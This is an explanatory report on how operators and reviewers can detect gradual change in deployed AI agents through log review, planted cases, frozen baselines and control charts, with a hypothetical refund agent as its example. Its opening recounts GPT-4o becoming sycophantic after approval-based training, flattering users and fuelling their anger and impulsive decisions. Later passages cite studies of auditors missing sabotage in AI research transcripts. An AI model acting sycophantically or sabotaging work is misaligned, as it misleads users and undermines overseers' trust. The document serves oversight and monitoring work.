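Two AI developers have published accounts of changes that they recognised late. OpenAI described the first in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

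OpenAI's automatic tests looked good before the release, and the small share of users given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

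OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the following weekend. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This was an abrupt change that a reviewer comparing conversations from before and after the update could have looked for. Rating-based measures were poor at detecting it because people tend to like being agreed with, so a baseline made of user ratings would have recorded the update as an improvement. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought that this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar loop, in which developers treat approval as evidence of good work and the system learns to win approval.

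### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing error much worse, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

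Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its benchmarks had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

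Each bug started abruptly, but the overall decline could easily have looked gradual because one small bug spread and others followed. Reading logs at random would not have helped much at the start. A sample of 200 Sonnet 4 requests from early August would have contained one or two misrouted ones on average, and their answers were not necessarily bad. Comparing results by server would have been more useful, if the logs recorded which server handled each request.

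Anthropic said that its privacy rules had limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. This protects users, but it leaves investigators with complaints from people who noticed a problem and few ordinary conversations to compare them with.

Both accounts come from the companies themselves. In both, users' experience after release did more to expose the problem than testing before release.

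### How long operators keep logs

Reviewers can compare new logs with old ones only if the old ones still exist, and providers often delete theirs quickly. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept abuse-monitoring logs of business customers' API use for up to 30 days. In August of that year, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumer conversations for five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. An operator that wants a longer record of its own agent therefore has to store one itself.

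The EU AI Act requires AI systems it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers of these systems, and organisations that use them, must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law can require personal data to be deleted sooner.

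These duties have not started yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The furniture shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would have to choose its own period.

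Deleting old logs turns a fixed baseline into a rolling one, even if nobody chose that, and six months of logs is a short record for detecting gradual change. Suppose the rate of late refunds from a shop's AI agent rises steadily from 2% in one March to 8% in the next. If the shop deletes logs after six months, the oldest ones left in the second March are from September, when the rate was already 5%. With a 30-day limit, reviewers can only compare 8% with 7.5%.

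Saving each month's flag rate before deleting the logs preserves the trend but not the evidence behind it. The shop could no longer rescore the March logs to check for rater drift. It also couldn't answer new questions, such as whether the agent asks customers what went wrong less often in September than it did in March, unless someone had counted this in March.

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations settle log access and retention periods as conditions of the contract before they adopt an agent. If the law allows it, the shop could keep a random sample of a few hundred March logs, with personal details removed, instead of every log. This would preserve much of what it needs for comparisons over time, as long as the intervals between dates stay intact. The sample has to include logs that nobody flagged, because those are the only place to find what the reviewers missed at the time.

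## Which review designs detect gradual change

No published trial seems to have compared how well different ways of reviewing AI logs reveal change over time. In April 2026, Dubois and colleagues wrote that the field still needs rigorous studies of which log-analysis strategies work best and when. *Atlas* (2026) and *AgentGUI* (2026) each tested a display for long agent runs, with 14 and eight people respectively, to see how well they understood individual runs. The furniture shop therefore has to base its review design on evidence from related work, such as mammography, accounting and tests of AI judges.

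### Which earlier period to compare with

Radiologists compare a new mammogram with the woman's earlier ones when these are available. *The Effects of Prior Mammography Screening* reports that radiologists in Taiwan recalled 9.7% of women at a first visit but only 4.2% at follow-up visits, when they had earlier images. They also found fewer cancers at follow-up visits, 4.9 per 1,000 women compared with 7.4 at first visits. This doesn't prove that comparing images made radiologists miss cancers, because a first visit also picks up cancers that have been growing for years.

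*Subsequent mammography reduces recall and increases breast cancer detection*, an audit of 19,377 mammograms from 2023 and 2024, found positive results in 12.3% of first examinations and 7.7% of later ones. Detection was higher at the later examinations, the opposite of the Taiwanese result. But about 74% of the women at first examinations were in their forties, when breast cancer is less common, compared with 28% of those at later ones.

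Both audits are consistent with the idea that an earlier record prevents false alarms, because the reader can see that an odd feature was already there. Their findings on detection conflict, and neither tested whether a recent image or an older one is the better baseline. They therefore don't show whether the shop should compare September's logs with August's or with March's.

Accountants face a similar choice when an error builds up over several years. The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates company reporting, addressed this choice in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006). In their example, a company overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. One common method, rollover, counts only the current year's error of $20. The other, iron curtain, counts the full $100 error in the year-end balance.

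Rollover can let a large error build up because each year's share looks too small to matter. The staff knew of companies where the accumulated error had grown so large that removing it in one year would have distorted that year's income. With iron curtain, a company that corrects the balance in year five appears to have no error, even though the $80 correction for earlier years distorts year five's income. The staff therefore told companies to measure errors both ways and to adjust their accounts if either figure was large enough to matter to investors.

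The rollover method works like a rolling baseline and the iron curtain method like a fixed one. In the second March, the refund agent's late-refund rate is 8%, half a percentage point above the previous month's and six points above the first March's. If the shop then restores the old agent, April's rate returns to 2% and the fixed comparison shows nothing unusual. The monthly comparison shows a fall from 8% to 2%, which should prompt someone to ask what went wrong before April.

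Using both baselines takes little extra work because the same flags serve for both, although a second test adds some false alarms. The shop should also decide in advance how large a difference matters on each comparison. Neither comparison can detect a change in the reviewers' own standard. The bulletin is staff guidance, not a formal rule, and it gives no figures on how many errors companies caught by following it, but it is good evidence that relying on a rolling comparison has caused trouble in practice.

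### What the reviewer sees

Many managers see performance reported as red, amber or green. Suppose the shop shows late refunds as amber from 4% and red from 6%. If the rate rises by half a point a month from 2% in March, the display stays green through June, when the rate is 3.5%. A table of monthly figures would show the rise, but the reader would have to judge which differences are more than chance. A control chart plots the same figures with limits for ordinary variation, so it shows the rise and helps the reader judge whether it is more than chance.

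That advantage depends on people using the chart, and Kudrna, Bird and colleagues (2022) noted in *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* that few hospital boards in England did. They examined 40 board papers from 20 hospitals to see whether short training sessions led to more charts. They didn't test whether directors make better decisions with a chart than with a table or coloured ratings. The simulations described earlier support the chart's alarm rule, but they didn't involve human readers.

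Charting the mix of cases alongside performance can be useful. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* used both charts for an AI tool that predicts the results of blood tests for infection in emergency patients. The tool's monthly performance stayed within its limits, but the share of patients admitted to hospital went outside its own limits. At the shop, a second chart could show the share of refund requests that arrive late. A rise in both charts would suggest the customers had changed, though the agent might have changed as well.

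The nearest trial of a display for AI behaviour covers minutes rather than months. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 246 people to talk to a chatbot with no display, a fixed display or a display that updated after every message. The displays showed scores for traits such as flattery and empathy, calculated from the model's internal activations. After ten minutes, participants rated the chatbot's behaviour. Their ratings were closer to the scores with a display than without one, and closer with the updating display than with the fixed one. Both differences were fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation.

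This result partly reflects how well people read the display, because the researchers checked the ratings against the same kind of score that the display had shown. The updating display included a graph of one trait over the whole conversation, and after each message it highlighted the trait that had changed most since the previous message. Karny and colleagues added these cues because they worried that people would miss changes in the display itself. But a trait that moves slightly in the same direction every time may never be the one that changed most, so highlighting the trait furthest from its starting point would work better for gradual change.

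### Old and new logs side by side

A reviewer who sees an old log and a new one together doesn't have to rely on memory, and the layout makes comparison part of the task. *AgentLens* (2026), a system for evaluating coding agents, pairs logs of two agents handling the same request. Its developers use the pairs to check whether a change to the agent, its tools or the surrounding software has made the work worse. An AI judge reads both logs, along with a separate review of each. The developers also swap the order of the logs to check whether their position affects the judge's preference.

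Human reviewers would need the same precaution, and they should not see the labels "old" and "new". Dubois and colleagues warn that position bias is hard to control when a judge compares pairs. Scoring each log separately makes it harder to keep the scale consistent, but they think that problem is easier to fix than position bias. They list the choice between the two methods as an open question.

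The two logs in each pair need to come from matching requests, because ordinary logs differ in too many other ways. To create these pairs, the shop would have to send old requests to the current agent in a test environment. Each judgement also takes twice as long because the reviewer has to read two logs, so a reviewer who spends three minutes on a log completes ten comparisons an hour.

This design seems best for detecting changes in manner, such as longer apologies or missing questions. It is poor at detecting an increase in a rare fault, because in 100 pairs a rise from 2% to 4% adds only about two faulty logs. It also can't reveal a fault that both versions share unless the reviewer checks each log against the policy. The evidence for using it with human reviewers is weak, since AgentLens relies on an AI judge and nobody has measured how much slow change people find this way.

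### Old logs mixed blind among new ones

Hiding old logs with agreed labels in the normal queue can reveal whether the reviewers' standard has changed. Trend rescoring is a similar check for exam markers. The closest evidence from AI monitoring comes from Li, but the reviewer in that study was an AI judge, not a human.

Li's results show how much the number of old items matters. With 50 old items, and the judge rescoring one of them for every 20 new items, the method detected a real change of judge model in only 4 of 60 runs. With 200 old items and one rescoring for every five new items, it detected the same change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. Even then, the method typically needed about 500 items to detect the change.

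Using too few old items can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In another test, the judge became much harsher while the system stayed the same. With the smaller set, the falling scores usually triggered the system alarm long before enough old items had been rescored to reveal the change in the judge. As a result, Li's rule attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other. A team that adds five old logs a month to its review queue could similarly mistake a change in its reviewers for a change in its agent.

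This design takes up reviewers' time with old logs whose answers the shop already knows. It also can't test how well reviewers handle problems that arose after the shop chose those logs.

### Planted cases

Planted problems instead show how many problems reviewers miss. They can also be used to try to reduce misses, by keeping reviewers alert or making problems seem less rare, but the evidence for this use is discouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted cases in a breast-screening task and found that they did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each case.

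Tests with planted errors tend to overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on an AI system that answers questions by querying a database. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. Four checks with fixed rules held back every planted error of their kind, and the checks that used an AI judge held back 70% to 90% of theirs. But when the model made its own mistakes, the system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers. The planted results were also somewhat inflated, because the system had held back more than a third of the correct answers before the researchers planted errors in them.

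The hit rate also depends on how obvious the planted errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A gradual change usually begins with small faults, so a test with only blatant ones would overstate how early reviewers would notice it.

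Experts in the same study often recognised an error without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's rating was wrong and 17% when it was right. A log-review form should therefore ask what the reviewer noticed as well as what they decided, because reviewers who are good at spotting errors may still not change their final verdicts.

Adding 20 planted logs to 200 ordinary ones takes about 10% more reading time, plus the time to write them. The result applies only to the kinds of problem that somebody thought to plant.

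### Short practice sets with frequent problems

In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes this low-prevalence effect as difficult to reduce.

Wolfe and colleagues had some success with short practice blocks in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether it was correct. Longer blocks followed, with rare targets and no feedback. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, people became more willing to report a target and remained so in the longer blocks. It explains that they used the practice to estimate how common targets were, so they expected more of them afterwards.

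The shop could start each session with ten practice logs, half of them with known problems, and show the answers. This practice can correct a criterion that has become too strict, but it doesn't make difficult problems easier to recognise, and it causes more false alarms. If it returned the stricter reviewer in the first section's table to the original criterion, that reviewer would find four more problem logs per 1,000 reviewed and wrongly flag about 69 more sound ones.

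Practice can also interfere with the comparison over time. If the shop introduces it in June, the flag rate may rise even though the agent hasn't changed. The shop should either start practice in the first March or measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate before and after introducing it. There is reasonable laboratory evidence that practice changes people's readiness to flag, but nobody has tested how long the change lasts among people who read logs every week.

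### Second readers

A second reader can catch problems that the first missed through a lapse or a gap in knowledge. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs of readers missed significantly fewer targets than single readers. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that people auditing research transcripts did little better than chance. Combining two audits raised the average score for identifying faults from 21.9% to 33.9%.

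The gain from a second reader depends on how much the readers' mistakes overlap. Two readers who each catch 80% of problems and have a 10% false-alarm rate would together catch 96% if their mistakes were independent, but their combined false-alarm rate would be 19%. If both overlook the same difficult logs, the second reader adds little. Giving readers different things to look for may help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports another experiment, in which people missed fewer rare targets when each of them searched for different types than when everyone searched for all of them. At the shop, one reviewer could check refunds against the policy while another looked at how the agent treated the customer.

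Double reading nearly doubles the cost and is poor at detecting gradual change in the reviewers' standards. If the whole team slowly comes to accept generous exceptions, both readers will pass them and their agreement will stay high.

### AI filtering before human reading

Filtering helps with rare problems because people can't read enough logs to find many of them. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 sessions in a month and 200 of them contain a problem. An AI filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would pass 670 logs to the reviewers, 180 of which would contain a problem. A random sample of 670 logs would include about 13 with a problem.

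People then see only what the filter selects. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used a language-model tool to find particular behaviours in agent logs, then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. This shows how many flags are correct, but not how many problems the tool missed. Dubois and colleagues advise also checking logs that the filter did not flag, which takes a lot of reading when problems are rare. In the example, 200 unflagged logs would contain an average of 0.4 missed problems at a hit rate of 90%, and still only about two if the hit rate dropped to 50%. Rescoring a frozen set of logs with many known problems would reveal the drop much sooner.

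AI filters may be worst at noticing that something is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. If the refund agent gradually stopped asking customers what went wrong, that would also be an omission. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the systems that caught the most errors may also have wrongly flagged the most passages.

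Filters that encode known faults have a similar limit. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a system of AI agents in which an earlier study recorded 22 incidents. Audits based on past incidents blocked 87% of repeats but would not have prevented any new kind of failure. People noticed about 70% of the incidents by looking at the output as users saw it. A later automatic observer rechecks every known pattern daily, whereas past incidents had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to detect. It caught none of the four incidents that its developers had set aside to test it. This evidence comes from only one system, but it supports using programs to check for known faults and keeping some human time for reading randomly selected logs.

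Filtering can also change how carefully people judge. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied 71 auditors who tried to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI. Their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with help from other AI agents, but they often accepted the AI detector's assessment of the results with little change. The shop could reduce this risk by hiding the filter's verdicts and mixing flagged logs with unflagged ones.

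### A monthly protocol with numbers

The furniture shop can combine several of these designs. A program can find late refunds by comparing dates, so suppose the reviewers look for policy breaches that take judgement to recognise, such as an exception made for a poor reason. The protocol has five steps:

1. In the first March, set aside 600 logs as a frozen set, of which 120 contain a known problem. Two experienced people agree on the labels and record their reasons. A random 600 would contain only about 12 problems, so the others come from complaints, supervisors' corrections and edited logs.
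2. Each month, draw 600 new logs at random and 200 from the frozen set, including 40 with a problem. Shift the dates in the old logs, shuffle all 800 and give them to the reviewers in short batches.
3. Have a supervisor reread every flagged log, without knowing which ones are old, and confirm or reject each flag.
4. Keep a CUSUM of the old problem logs that the reviewers or the supervisor failed to recognise. This is the reviewer chart.
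5. Keep a second CUSUM of the confirmed problems among the new logs. This is the agent chart.

Suppose that at first the reviewers flag 80% of problem logs and 1% of sound ones, and that the supervisor makes no mistakes. The table gives the expected results for September in four cases. When the agent gets worse, the share of new logs with a problem rises from 2% in March to 5% in September.

| What has changed by September | New logs flagged, out of 600 | Confirmed | Old problem logs flagged, out of 40 | Estimated problems in the 600 |
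|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 10 | 32 | 12 |
| The agent is worse | 30 | 24 | 32 | 30 |
| Reviewers flag more readily | 28 | 11 | 36 | 12 |
| The agent is worse and reviewers are more lenient | 15 | 15 | 20 | 30 |

In the third row, reviewers flag 90% of problem logs and 3% of sound ones. In the last row, they flag 50% of problem logs and almost no sound ones. The final column is the number of confirmed problems divided by the hit rate on the old logs. In the last row, for example, the hit rate is 20 out of 40, so the 15 confirmed problems imply about 30 in total.

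The number of flags alone would be misleading. It is the same when nothing has changed as when the agent gets worse while reviewers become more lenient. It is also nearly the same when the agent gets worse as when reviewers start flagging more readily. The supervisor's check distinguishes the last two cases, because most of the extra flags from reviewers who flag more readily turn out to be wrong. The old logs alone would not distinguish them in one month, since the difference between 32 and 36 could easily be chance.

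The charts combine evidence from successive months. For the agent chart, the baseline is 1.6% of new logs confirmed as problems, the rate worth detecting is 3.2% and the limit is 4. This gives a false alarm about once every 21 months, by the approximation used earlier. For the reviewer chart, the baseline is a miss rate of 20%, the rate worth detecting is 40% and the limit is also 4. This gives a false alarm roughly once every 18 months.

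If the agent's true problem rate rises by half a percentage point a month and the reviewers stay the same, the agent chart is expected to pass its limit in July, when the rate is 4%. The reviewer chart stays low, so the shop can look for the cause in the logs.

If the reviewers' hit rate also falls by five points a month, the agent chart is at only about 1.9 at the end of September, less than half its limit. But the reviewer chart passes its limit in July, when the hit rate is 60%, so the shop knows to correct its count of problems. Dividing July's 14 confirmed problems by 0.6 gives a corrected rate of about 4% of the 600 logs. The shop has then found both changes, whereas under Li's rule it would have found only a change of judge.

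At three minutes per log, the reviewers spend 40 hours a month on review, including ten on old logs. The supervisor spends two and a half hours at the start rereading about 50 logs. Two people each spend 30 hours labelling the frozen set, not counting the time to find or write the problem logs.

### Where the protocol fails

A single month's estimate is rough. In the last row of the table, the estimate could fall anywhere between about 12 and 48 problem logs by chance, so the shop should rely on the charts or on several months of estimates combined.

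The correction assumes that reviewers are as good at recognising current problems as old ones. If they catch 80% of the old problems but only 50% of the real ones in the new logs, the true number is 1.6 times the estimate. A constant gap would not hide a rise, but one that grows because the agent's faults become subtler or take a new form could. Suppose the extra problems in September are all of a kind that no reviewer recognises. The reviewers would confirm ten problems and flag 32 old ones, as if nothing had changed, while the true number rose from 12 to 30. To have some chance of noticing, the shop would need people to read a few logs each month without a checklist, and perhaps side-by-side comparisons with replayed requests from March.

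Reviewers may also spot the hidden old logs, because they recognise a discontinued lamp or a case they judged three months ago, and treat them more carefully than the rest. Their hit rate on these logs would then be higher than in ordinary work. The shop could occasionally ask reviewers to guess which logs in a batch were old. If they guess much better than chance, the shop needs to use different logs or hide the old ones better.

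Like planted cases, the old logs make problems more common than in ordinary work. When the agent's own problem rate is 2%, about 6.5% of the 800 logs contain a problem. This higher rate may affect how readily reviewers flag problems.

The labels stay valid only while the shop wants the same behaviour. If it extends the refund period from 30 days to 45, the behaviour in some logs previously labelled as problems becomes correct, and reviewers who apply the new rule will appear to have become lenient. Li's method has the same limit, because it treats the human labels as a fixed standard. The shop would have to relabel the affected logs, restart the reviewer chart and record the date.

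Even when the protocol correctly shows that problems have become more common, the cause may be a change in what customers ask for. The shop can check this by comparing rates within each type of request and sending March's requests to the current agent.
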